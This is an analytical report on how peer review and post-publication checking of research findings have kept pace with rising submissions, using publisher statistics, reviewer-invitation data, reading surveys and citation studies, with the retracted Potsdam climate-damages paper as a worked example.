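# Scrutiny per paper as research output grows faster than reviewers and readers

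## How a research finding gets checked, and how checking is counted

Researchers publish their findings in papers, which doctors use to choose treatments, engineers use to choose materials, and other researchers use as a starting point for their own work. Some findings are wrong. To catch them, journals and conferences ask outside experts to examine a paper before publishing it, which is called peer review. After publication, anyone may read the paper closely, rerun the analysis or repeat the experiment. All of this takes expert time, and the number of papers has been growing faster than the time experts have to check them. AI systems that help write papers, or write them outright, are widening the gap.

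An examination of a finding counts as a *check* if it could have exposed a central error, one that would overturn the finding. Checks include a careful review, a replication, a reanalysis of the data, a proof in a formal language that a computer program verifies step by step, and a use that would fail if the finding were false. Glancing at the abstract or citing the paper does not count.

One paper illustrates the stages of checking. "The economic commitment of climate change", published in *Nature* in April 2024, projected the worldwide economic losses from a warming climate. The researchers, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, retracted it in December 2025. According to Kun.uz's *Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors found* (2025), part of the problem was that incorrect economic data for one country, Uzbekistan, from 1995 to 1999 had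 skewed the global result.

### Before publication

An editor first decides whether to send a submission out for review, and a refusal at this stage is called a desk rejection. Nikolić (2026), in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, describes it as one person's rapid decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief inspection. Editors often do this work unpaid. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, roughly estimate that 45 of every 100 journal submissions are rejected this way. An editor can spot a paper on the wrong subject, a plainly weak design or careless writing, but not a wrong number deep in a dataset. Because they have so little time, editors also rely on screening signals, which are visible features, such as polished prose, that they use to guess the quality of the rest of the paper.

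Editors often disagree about desk decisions. *Desk Rejection Decisions* (Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the three chief editors of a public-health journal independently judged the same 30 manuscripts, all three agreed on only 13. The sample is small and comes from one journal. But the editors differed mainly over soft criteria such as novelty, which have little to do with whether a finding is true, so most desk decisions are not checks in the sense above.

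Manuscripts that editors don't reject outright go to reviewers, usually two or three researchers from the same field. Journals rarely pay them. Aczel and colleagues mention a few exceptions, such as medical journals that pay for statistical reviews, and note that universities probably bear the cost through salaries. In surveys, reviewers report spending roughly five to eight hours on a review, and Aczel and colleagues use six. Per 100 submissions, they assume three reviews for each of the 30 that a journal accepts and two for each of the 25 it rejects after review. That comes to 140 reviews and 840 hours, or 8.4 hours per submission and 28 per accepted paper.

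Despite these hours, reviewers miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major errors into each of several test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, in the first paper, and training hardly improved on that. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes two other trials with similar results. Reviewers found two of eight weaknesses in one trial and about a third of ten major errors in the other, where 68% of them also failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Three reviewers who each find 29% of errors would together find about 64% if they found errors independently. They probably find fewer, because some errors in the *BMJ* trial were much easier to spot than others, so a second and third reviewer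 will often find what the first did.

And those errors were all visible in the manuscript. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* explains that journals rarely require authors to submit their data and code, so a statistical reviewer cannot tell whether the programming was right. *CODECHECK*, a proposal for running authors' code during review, recounts how the editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa requested raw data for 41 manuscripts before sending them out for review. Authors withdrew 21, and 19 of the remaining 20 failed review. A reviewer would probably have had to work with the dataset to notice the error in the Uzbekistan figures, and *Nature* published the paper.

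### After publication

From here on, nobody has the job of checking. Preprints, which authors post publicly before or without peer review, start at this point. Readers find errors in the course of their own work, such as arithmetic that does not add up, an image that appears twice, or a claim that clashes with what they know. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* cites reports that experienced investigators commonly find errors by reading in their own field. It also cites a close examination of 50 unretracted clinical trials, which found mathematical or factual discrepancies in 24 of them. But ordinary reading leaves many errors unflagged. In research on one type of brain haemorrhage in animals, *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 articles with image problems. Nobody had flagged 231 of them before,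 though some were more than ten years old.

A finding can also be checked through *downstream use*, which is any later work or product that relies on it. Users supply the effort, usually without thinking of it as checking. The use tests the finding only if they would notice something going wrong were the finding false. A chemist who follows a faulty recipe gets the wrong substance and finds out within the week. Central banks relied widely on the Potsdam projections, as Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported. But a bank that uses a forecast of future losses can't yet see whether it is too high, so none of that use tested the projections. At most, the paper's prominence may have made it a more attractive target for critics.

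Reanalysis and replication are deliberate tests, which researchers carry out on grants or in their own time. SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, tested findings from the social and behavioural sciences in three ways, which the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) defines:

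- *Reproducibility* is whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. A test of it exposes slips in code and reporting, but it repeats any fault in the data.
- *Robustness* is whether other reasonable analyses of the same data agree. This exposes a conclusion that hangs on one choice by the analyst.
- *Replicability* is whether new data give the same answer. This can expose a fluke or a bad dataset, though not where the fault lies.

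Results reproduced at least approximately for 74% of 143 papers, but replicated for only 49% of 164 papers. Tyner and colleagues (2026) stress in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed from the old one in a way that matters.

Such tests are also rare. SCORE checked 600 papers for available data and found them for only 24%. For its replications, the programme started with 3,900 papers, made 1,500 of them eligible and completed replications for 164. Which papers were replicated depended partly on what was feasible and who was willing. Even when data are available, few people request them to check a result. Of 172 requests to a US repository of heart, lung and blood research between 2000 and 2016, two were for reproducing a result, according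 to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*.

Scrutiny after publication exposed the problems in the Potsdam paper. *Nature* published two critiques, and an examination showed how heavily the result depended on including Uzbekistan.

Correction is the last stage, when readers are told about an error that somebody has already found. The journal's editors and publisher make the decision, often after negotiating with the authors. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes guidance that calls for a correction when a small error leaves the conclusions standing, and a retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. The Potsdam researchers revised their analysis in August 2025, but *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors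 retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The paper was retracted about twenty months after publication. Another *Nature* paper, on the atmosphere's part in droughts, was retracted for calculation errors in September 2026, fifteen months after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* (2026).

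Publishers often take years to act on concerns about a paper. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* followed almost 900 papers that its researchers had flagged to publishers. After a median of more than three years, publishers had reached a decision on fewer than a third. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports that only 21.5% of some 17,000 publications flagged by users on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers, received a correction.

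### Four measures

*Scrutiny per paper* is the expert time spent examining papers, divided by the number of papers. *Coverage* is the share of findings that have been checked at least once. *Use-weighted coverage* is the same share, with each finding weighted by how much later work relies on it. The *detection rate* is the probability that a check exposes an existing error. In the *BMJ* trial, it was about 0.29 for one reviewer and one major error.

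The first two are different. Suppose reviewers have 300 hours for 100 papers with one finding each. They can spend three hours on each paper or all 300 hours on ten of them.

| | Spread evenly | Spent on ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on each paper examined | 3 | 30 |
| Scrutiny per paper | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Coverage, if 3 hours are enough for a check | 100% | 10% |
| Coverage, if a check takes 6 hours | 0% | 10% |

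Scrutiny per paper is the same in both columns, while coverage can range from 0% to 100%. Which plan is better depends on the other two measures. Suppose that 20 of the 100 findings are false, scattered at random, and that a three-hour check has a detection rate of 0.3, while a thirty-hour check, long enough to rerun an analysis, has a rate of 0.9. The even spread then exposes six false findings and the concentrated plan about two. But if the ten chosen papers attract 80% of all later reliance, use-weighted coverage under the concentrated plan is 80%, and a false finding, weighted by its use, has a 72% chance of exposure, against 30% under the even spread. The even spread therefore exposes more false findings, but the concentrated plan is more likely to expose the ones people rely on, provided somebody can tell in advance which ten papers will be used most.

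At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, about three reviewers read every paper, which takes roughly six expert hours per submission by the estimate in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). The paper simulates a design in which an AI system turns back unready papers, researchers rank short summaries of the rest, and only 300 papers in 1,000 get full reviews. In the simulation, expert time falls to 3.4 hours per submission, and the conference accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank in the top 3–10%, against 74% under the current process. But the share of papers that any expert reads in full falls from 100% to 30%. The ranking also reflects readers' shared judgment; the experiments behind the model measured how far reviewers agree, not whether they are right.

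### Why reviewing time does not follow output

Journals that do not pay reviewers have no wage to raise when submissions increase, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. In most trades, more work raises wages, which draws in workers. Career incentives also discourage reviewing. Moreno (2026), drawing on experience as a journal's editor-in-chief, writes in *Peer Review at Capacity* that universities and funders reward another manuscript far more than several hours spent improving someone else's.

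The effect of more papers on reviewers' workload depends on why output is growing. If there are more researchers, the pool of reviewers grows too. In *Science Utopia* (2026), a simulation of research communities built on language models, growth in the number of researchers alone barely changed the number of reviews per active reviewer. When papers become easier to write, the same researchers each produce more, so output grows without a matching increase in reviewers.

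The labour needed to check a paper has not fallen as fast as the labour needed to produce one. Aczel and colleagues compare reviewing to live classical music, which still takes as many hours of skilled labour as it ever did while other things get cheaper. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that an author sets out an argument once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Judging validity, or whether the evidence supports the claim, takes the most work, since a reviewer can often form a first impression of novelty or importance from the abstract. The labour of writing a plausible paper also used to discourage some of the weak ones, and AI removes much of that labour.

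Reviewing time could even shrink. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models reviewers who give their time according to how much science they expect it to establish. In the model, as papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, editors find it harder to direct reviewers to the best work, and past some threshold reviewers may begin to withdraw. Bergstrom and Gross model a different feedback loop, in which more submissions make reviewing less accurate, and less accurate reviewing encourages more authors to take a chance on submitting. Both results are theoretical and depend on the models' assumptions. In Achim's model, the problem disappears if editors can observe quality directly.

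Some reviewing capacity is also unused. Moreno cites a study of biomedical journals in which the capacity to review could exceed demand under several assumptions, while a fifth of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviewing. Journals could spread the reviewing among more researchers or pay for it, and AI systems might reduce the effort each check takes. But someone has to arrange these changes, because making manuscripts easier to produce doesn't add reviewing time.

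How has scrutiny before and after publication changed as the number of papers has grown? If AI multiplies output several times over, what share of findings will anyone ever check, and will that share include the findings that other work depends on?

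## Journals since 2016: submissions and reviewer invitations

The usual reference for growth in articles is *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2023), which found about 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016. The totals come from Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic journals. The number of practising scientists grew little over those years, if at all, so the average scientist had more papers to write, review and edit, which is the strain in the title.

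The 47% rise is less unusual than it sounds. It works out at 6.6% a year, and Achim cites an estimate by Larsen and von Ins that scientific output grew by roughly 4–6% a year through much of the twentieth century. At 6% a year, output would have risen 42% in six years. The more surprising claim is that the number of articles kept growing at this pace while the number of scientists barely changed, and whether that is true depends on how one counts scientists.

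### Papers per scientist

Some earlier work suggests that scientists are no more productive than they used to be. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, looked at the early careers of more than 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. In recent decades researchers put their names on more papers, but they also had more co-authors. When Fanelli and Larivière counted fractionally, giving each author of a four-author paper a quarter of the credit, the increase disappeared.

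Fractional counting is the right method if the worry is about reviewing. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year, then start working in groups of five and still produce ten papers a year in total. Each name now appears on five papers instead of one, which looks like a fivefold rise in productivity, but there are still ten papers to review and ten people to review them. The fractional count stays at one paper each. If the fractional count has really been flat, the number of potential reviewers has grown in step with the number of papers.

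But this doesn't refute Hanson and colleagues. Fanelli and Larivière's data end in 2013, three years before the period in question begins. They also count papers per author, whereas Hanson and colleagues count papers per practising scientist. A master's student who helps with one paper and then leaves research counts as an author, but editors are unlikely to ask that student for a review. If such people make up a growing share of authors, papers per author can stay flat while papers per available reviewer rise.

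*The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) was published by Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, a system through which authors submit manuscripts and editors invite reviewers. It found that the average journal on ScholarOne had 304 authors in 2018 and 401 in 2024. The report takes this as a sign of larger research teams, though a journal that received more papers would also have more authors. The figures don't show how many of these authors could review.

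The dispute may also be out of date. Kusumegi and colleagues, whose estimates Achim cites, found that researchers produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after they began using language models, depending on the field and the researcher. If other researchers see similar gains, output per scientist has risen since 2022 by any method of counting.

### From special issues to a surge in submissions

Hanson and colleagues also examined which publishers had grown. They collected data on millions of papers, partly by scraping publishers' websites and partly by asking the publishers. From this data they built five measures, which cover how fast each publisher has grown, how long it takes to process a manuscript, and how often its articles are cited. Growth was uneven, and some publishers had expanded by hosting special issues, which are collections of articles on one theme, usually with a guest editor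 who invites researchers to contribute. Articles in special issues also went from submission to publication faster than other articles.

A fast decision is weak evidence of a shallow review. A review takes about six hours, and most of the months between submission and acceptance are spent on waiting and on the authors' revisions, so a publisher could save weeks without reducing the time reviewers spend reading. The invitations to contribute matter more here. Researchers need publications to win grants, and Hanson and colleagues think offers of space in special issues probably led researchers to write more papers than they otherwise would have.

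They also found that journals' impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, rose year after year across much of the industry. Many readers use the impact factor as a rough guide to which journals to trust. If nearly every journal's impact factor is rising, a high one is a less reliable guide than it used to be.

Up to 2022, part of the growth came from publishers adding capacity. In 2025, however, the largest publishers reported that submissions grew much more than published articles. The figures below come from RELX's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) for Elsevier, which RELX owns, from *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), and from Research Information's *MDPI reports 12 per cent rise in submissions in 2025 annual results*. Elsevier's growth rate comes from Achim.

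| Publisher | Submissions in 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Articles published in 2025 | Articles published per 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 4.2 million | about 20% | 795,000 | 19 |
| Springer Nature | 3.1 million | more than 30% | 539,000 | 17 |
| MDPI | 669,000 | 12% | 261,576 | 39 |

MDPI, which got much of its earlier growth from special issues, grew the least of the three. arXiv, the preprint archive, grew by 14% in the same year.

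Submission counts can include the same manuscript several times, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If journals become more selective, authors resubmit the same manuscripts more often, and submissions rise even if nobody writes anything new. In 2024 Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions and, according to RELX's *Unique contributions*, published about 720,000 articles, or 4.9 submissions for each article. In 2025 the ratio was 5.3. The 20% growth in submissions therefore splits into about 10% more articles and 9% more submissions per article. Some of that 9% is probably papers resubmitted after rejection, and some is new work that Elsevier turned down, but the totals don't show the share of each.

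In the first half of 2026, Elsevier's submissions again grew by more than 20%, while the number of articles it published rose by 7%, according to RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, attributed the growth in submissions to more researchers, more research spending and tools that make researchers more productive. His view that the number of researchers is still growing conflicts with Hanson and colleagues, though he gave no figure. Engstrom also suggested that worries about research integrity might be leading authors to choose well-known journals, which would move submissions between publishers without adding to the total. He expects growth to slow to the low double digits, which would still be above the high single digits he gave as the historical rate.

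Growth in submissions is speeding up at journals that use ScholarOne. Dahl, who runs the system for Silverchair, reported in a post on the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen* that these journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a 17% increase the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that received fewer than 15 per quarter in 2025, and 20% at journals that received more than 1,500.

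Dahl offers two explanations for the gap. Researchers in growing fields and countries may be finding new places to publish, or people may be sending low-effort, AI-assisted manuscripts to the journals least able to screen them out. Another explanation is that some of the gap is a statistical artefact. The journals with the fewest submissions in 2025 include some that happened to have a bad year and some that had only just opened, and both would be expected to grow in 2026 without any surge. The 81% increase also amounts to few manuscripts per journal. A journal that received 14 submissions in a quarter now gets about 25, while one that received 1,500 gets another 300. Still, eleven extra manuscripts are a burden for a part-time editor with no staff, and Dahl says that many of the smallest journals are run this way.

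Editors have handled much of the extra volume by rejecting papers without sending them for review. Between 2022 and 2025, these desk rejections grew by 72% on ScholarOne, while total decisions on submissions grew by 43%. The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Together, these figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%.

They also allow a rough estimate of how many more manuscripts went to reviewers. If editors desk-rejected 45 of every 100 submissions in 2022, the share that Aczel and colleagues assume for journals in general, they sent the other 55 out for review. For every 100 submissions in 2022 there would be 143 in 2025, of which editors would desk-reject 77 and send 66 to reviewers. Reviewers would then receive 19% more manuscripts, from 43% more submissions. The increase would be 27% if the desk-rejection share in 2022 was 35%, and 8% if it was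 55%. In all three cases, the number of manuscripts sent to reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of submissions.

### Reviewer invitations

ScholarOne also has the most detailed record of what happens when editors ask for reviews. By its owner's estimate the system handles about one in four scholarly articles worldwide. Silverchair (2026) analysed eight years of its data for the second edition of its report on peer review, along with a survey of more than 2,000 reviewers, authors and editors. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) gives the main results. The pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018, and the number of invitations by "over 100%". The acceptance rate of invitations, meaning the share of invited reviewers who agree, fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. (Silverchair itself dates the fall to 2018–2025.)

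The report's most quoted figure is that an editor now sends 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3. This is one divided by the invitation acceptance rate, which fell from 0.43 to 0.22, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

The decline began long before chatbots could write papers. In a 2017 study that Achim cites, Fox and colleagues found that the share of invitations that led to a completed review at six ecology and evolution journals fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Künzli and colleagues found a similar decline at two public-health journals. In a 2016 survey that Felisi et al. (2026) cite, 75% of editors said that finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. The ScholarOne rate fell faster than the rate in ecology, by about 9% or 10% of its value each year compared with about 3%. The comparison is loose because Fox and colleagues counted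 completed reviews, while Silverchair counts agreements to review, some of which never lead to a review.

Silverchair reports that for every 100 invitations to review, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. These waits can overlap, so the total doesn't directly measure how long authors are delayed.

The evidence on actual delay is confusing. According to Saver, in *Future of peer review*, the 2026 edition puts the median time from submission to acceptance 23 days higher in 2025 than in 2018. By contrast, the 2025 edition, with data up to 2024, reported that average publishing times had fallen by 6 to 19 days across five fields, with the largest drop of any year in 2024. Both could be right if times rose sharply in 2025, or if the two editions averaged over different journals. Either way, the company's summary figures need some care.

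### Reviews per paper

If the number of invitations has exactly doubled, the increase has just about offset the fall in the acceptance rate. In 2018, 100 invitations produced 43 agreements to review. At the lower rate of 22%, 200 invitations produce 44.

The reviews would also come from a larger pool of reviewers. With 54% more reviewers in the pool and 2% more reviews, the average member agrees to about a third fewer reviews than in 2018. The larger pool therefore makes the fall in participation look worse, unless it contains many people whom editors rarely ask.

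But "over 100%" is a minimum, and an increase of 150%, which would also fit the description, would change the answer considerably. The change in reviews per paper also depends on how much submissions grew, which can be estimated from the system's older and newer totals. Clarivate's *The world of submissions* (2018), published when Clarivate owned ScholarOne, gives regional figures that add up to about 1.3 million original submissions in 2012 and 2.0 million in 2017, or growth of nearly 9% a year. One more year at that rate gives about 2.2 million for 2018. Silverchair reports in its review of the year that its products processed 3.86 million submissions in 2025, which is roughly 75% more than in 2018, or somewhat less if the newer figure includes revised manuscripts.

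The table shows how the result depends on the growth in invitations. The last column assumes that editors desk-rejected 45% of submissions in 2018 and 54% in 2025, in line with the estimate above. Under that assumption, the number of manuscripts sent to reviewers rose by 46%.

| Invitations in 2025 compared with 2018 | Agreed reviews | Agreed reviews per submission | Agreed reviews per manuscript sent to reviewers |
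|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | up 2% | down 42% | down 30% |
| 2.5 times | up 28% | down 27% | down 12% |
| 3 times | up 53% | down 12% | up 5% |

Reviews per submission have very probably fallen. For them to hold steady, invitations would have had to grow about 3.4 times, and hardly anyone would describe that as an increase of "over 100%". For manuscripts that get past the editor's desk, the table is consistent with anything from a serious fall to a slight rise in reviews per manuscript.

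The second row is probably nearest the truth, with about a quarter fewer reviews per submission and a smaller fall, perhaps a tenth, for manuscripts that editors send out. According to the 2025 edition, reviewers' output between 2018 and 2024 rose by 93% in South Asia, 80% in Southeast Asia, 63% in East Asia and 60% in North Africa. It fell by 1.5% in Western Europe, 2% in South America and 5.7% in North America. If the four growing regions supplied a third of all reviews in 2018, which is a guess, the total rose by about a fifth, and invitations must have grown about 2.3 times. A 30% fall in reviews per manuscript also seems too large. An editor who used to get two reviews for each manuscript would now get 1.4, and editors would surely be complaining about deciding on a single review as loudly as they complain about refusals.

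All these growth figures include journals that have joined the system. Silverchair reported 475 new journal sites in twelve months, an increase of 6%. If the number of sites had grown at that rate for all seven years, it would have risen by 50%, which alone could account for most of the 54% rise in the reviewer pool. Ratios such as reviews per submission are less affected, because a new journal adds both reviewers and manuscripts.

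The number of reviews is also only a proxy for scrutiny per paper, which is measured in hours. Aczel and colleagues estimate that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on reviews in 2020. This estimate is useful for its scale but can't show a trend, because it multiplies the number of papers by an assumed number of reviews per paper and an assumed six hours per review. Repeating the calculation for 2025 with the same assumptions would show hours rising exactly as fast as papers, regardless of how much time reviewers actually spent.

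By the same method, at 8.4 hours each, the 700,000 extra submissions that Elsevier received in 2025 would need 5.9 million hours of reviewing, or a year of full-time work for about 3,500 people. If editors desk-reject three-quarters of the extra submissions, as the ScholarOne figures suggest, the total falls to about 2.6 million hours. RELX says it has more than 1.9 million reviewers, so the average would be less than an hour and a half each. That would be a small burden if the work were evenly spread, but a minority of researchers does most of the reviewing.

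Nobody seems to have measured whether the time spent on each review has changed. Neyazi, of the National University of Singapore, describes a workshop at which journal editors discussed declining review quality and suggested that reviewers read less thoroughly when they have more requests and little time. If they are right, scrutiny per paper has fallen more than the number of reviews has.

### Whether peer review is in crisis

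Silverchair's 2026 report describes peer review as under growing strain but "by most measures, still working", and the company warns that publishers, vendors and funders can all benefit from talk of a crisis. *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), draws on 39 interviews and a literature review. It concludes that peer review is at a breaking point and that the current model cannot last. Interviews can reveal what funders and publishers worry about but are poor at measuring capacity, so Silverchair's milder conclusion has more data behind it, though it comes from a company with something to sell.

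The best argument against a crisis is that a falling acceptance rate needn't mean that researchers have become less willing to review. Someone prepared to do four reviews a year will accept 44% of nine invitations but only 22% of eighteen, while doing the same amount of reviewing. Software has made it easy for editors to find names and send requests, and every request sent to an unsuitable person lowers the rate. The study of biomedical journals that Moreno cites, in which the capacity to review could exceed demand, fits this account.

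Silverchair calls this a targeting problem. The methods editors use most to find reviewers work worst, and an existing relationship best predicts whether someone will accept. Saver reports that 36% of reviewers in the survey said they accept because they know the editor, 26% because they care about the topic and 20% because they often read, publish in or review for the journal. Researchers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe, according to NISO, so editors who keep asking the same people in the same countries are probably overlooking willing reviewers elsewhere.

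Better targeting would save editors time and spare researchers a lot of email, but it is less clear how many reviews it would add. In the imaginary case above, the researcher who does four reviews a year would still do four, and editors would just find out sooner. Targeting increases the total only when it reaches people who would like to review more than they do. The growth in reviewing across Asia suggests there are many such people. That growth also makes it harder for editors to rely on personal relationships, since an editor in Boston is unlikely to know a newly qualified chemist in Dhaka.

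Silverchair has a commercial interest in the diagnosis of poor targeting. It sells ScholarOne to publishers, and its *Prophy Brings Explainable Reviewer Matching to ScholarOne Manuscripts* (2026) announced in October that the system would now recommend reviewers to editors and explain the choice. The company has also described the supply of reviewers in two ways. In product slides from June 2026, ScholarOne told customers that the pool of qualified reviewers "remains flat" while submissions climb, a month after the report put the pool's growth at 54%. Both descriptions may be right if editors would not consider many of the additional people qualified to review a manuscript, but in that case the 54% is a poor measure of growth in reviewing capacity. In November, Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, written for Silverchair about a discussion with two publishers at the Frankfurt book fair,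 introduced the subject by stating that submissions are outpacing reviewing capacity.

These concerns are a reason for some caution about the interpretation, especially the emphasis on targeting, but they don't make the underlying data wrong. The acceptance rate comes from the system's own logs, and Fox and colleagues found a trend in the same direction at journals they chose themselves.

Desk rejection is the other reason to doubt that reviewing is collapsing. If the additional manuscripts are mostly weak and editors reject most of them within days, reviewers can keep reading the better ones about as carefully as before, and scrutiny per published paper might have changed little. Elsevier's published articles grew by 7% in the first half of 2026, close to their long-term average, and Engstrom describes the growing selectivity as intentional. The argument depends on editors being able to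 recognise weak manuscripts from a quick look.

It also requires editors to reject manuscripts because they are weak, and some have begun to reject them for lack of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a bioinformatics paper no reviewer had read. The editors explained that submissions had risen dramatically and that reviewing capacity had not kept pace. Turner, a computational biologist, had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months and was turning down more requests than ever. One rejection letter isn't enough to tell how common this is. But ScholarOne's statistics would count such a rejection as a desk rejection, so some of the 72% increase may reflect a shortage of reviewers rather than more weak papers. Turner's paper was already online as a preprint, so other researchers could read it and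 build on it without waiting for a review.

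## Attention after publication: reading, citation and public criticism

Researchers read hundreds of articles a year and review only a few, so most of the time experts spend on a paper could come after publication. The longest record of this reading is a series of American surveys that began in 1977. In the 2012 round, reported in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (2015), Tenopir, King and colleagues asked academics at five universities how many articles they had read beyond the abstract in the past month and how long they had spent on the last one. They received 877 responses.

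### Reading time

The table gives the results for scientists and social scientists. The yearly totals are the monthly answers multiplied by twelve, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Survey | Articles read per year | Minutes per article | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| 2005 | 281 | 31 | 145 |
| 2012 | 264 | 31 | 136 |

Between 1977 and 2012 the number of articles academics read rose by three-quarters, but the time they spent reading rose by only about an eighth. They fitted in more articles mostly by reading each one faster. Tenopir and colleagues suggest that half an hour may be the shortest time in which anyone can read an article productively.

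*Nature* reported that scientists were reading fewer papers for the first time in 35 years, before anyone had tested the dip after 2005. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, recounts in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less?* (2014) that the survey answers were so skewed that a few heavy readers could move the average. One respondent in 2005, for example, claimed to have read 255 articles in a month. Only one university had taken part in both surveys. After Davis asked about this, the lead researcher reanalysed the data and found no statistical difference between the two years, and *Nature* changed its headline. His questions as a reader exposed a problem that the paper's peer reviewers had missed.

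*Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019) reports the next survey, an international one with 606 usable responses in 2018, mostly from people contacted through an engineering society and a publisher. Respondents reported reading an average of 19.9 articles a month and spending an average of 58.7 minutes on each, which the paper multiplies into 234 hours of reading a year. The medians were 10 articles and 30 minutes, which would make 60 hours. A typical researcher probably reads far less than the average suggests, while a minority reads a great deal.

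All these figures depend on memory and on who answers a survey about reading. The response rate in 2012 was under 8%, and nobody can calculate one for 2018. People may also change what they mean by reading. In a comment under Davis's post, someone from HighWire, a company that hosts journals online, described interviews in which researchers said they regularly read two or three journals in 2002 and eight to ten in 2012, though by then many of them meant that they read the emailed table of contents.

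Even so, dividing the number of articles each researcher reads by the number each writes gives a rough estimate of how much reading the average paper gets. Suppose a researcher reads 240 articles a year and writes one, counting each coauthored paper as a fraction. The average paper then gets about 240 readings, or 120 hours at half an hour each. Aczel and colleagues estimate that reviewing takes 28 hours per accepted paper. Survey respondents probably read more than most researchers do, but even a quarter of the estimated reading time would about equal the reviewing time. If researchers use AI to write twice as many papers and read no more than before, the average reading time per paper falls by half.

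Few of these readings are likely to be checks for errors. Half an hour is a twelfth of the average time reviewers spend on a review. When asked in 2018 about the last article they had read, 36% of respondents said they had read all of it with great care. In 2012, academics reported that 6% of readings made them question their own work, but the list of outcomes they could choose from didn't include finding an error in the article.

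Nobody seems to have repeated these surveys since AI summaries became common, though publishers have asked researchers how they use AI. Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 58% had used AI for work in 2025, and that 61% use it to find and summarise new studies. The 61% must be a share of AI users, or about 35% of all researchers. In Springer Nature's *AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions* (2025), only 23% said they use AI tools to look for content, compared with 65% for specialist search engines such as Google Scholar. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports that by March 2026, nearly half of the 10,480 researchers in another Springer Nature survey often used AI to gather information and edit text. The share was 48% among those with under three years' experience and 34% among those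 with twenty years or more.

None of this shows whether people read fewer papers in full. One respondent asks for a summary to help decide whether to read a paper, which is also what abstracts are for. Someone who stops at the summary is unlikely to notice that the numbers in a table are inconsistent, because the summary usually gives the conclusion without the table. But if summaries help people skip irrelevant papers, they could have more time to read the relevant ones carefully.

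### Citations in large fields

The surveys don't show which papers people read. Citations are a rough guide, but academics in 2012 had cited, or planned to cite, only 43% of what they read, and people sometimes cite papers they haven't opened.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that in years when a field publishes more papers, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already famous, as in electrical and electronic engineering.

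| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

(The 43.7% is so high that the ranking probably leaves out papers nobody cited that year.)

The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers receive about as many citations each year as they did the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer and those further down receive up to a quarter fewer.

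Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to work they already know, so authors tie their own papers to well-known ones. They also suggest that when new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete with each other, and none gets enough attention to spread through the field. In small fields, papers that reached the top 0.1% most cited took about nine years to get there, while in the largest fields papers typically got there within a year or not at all.

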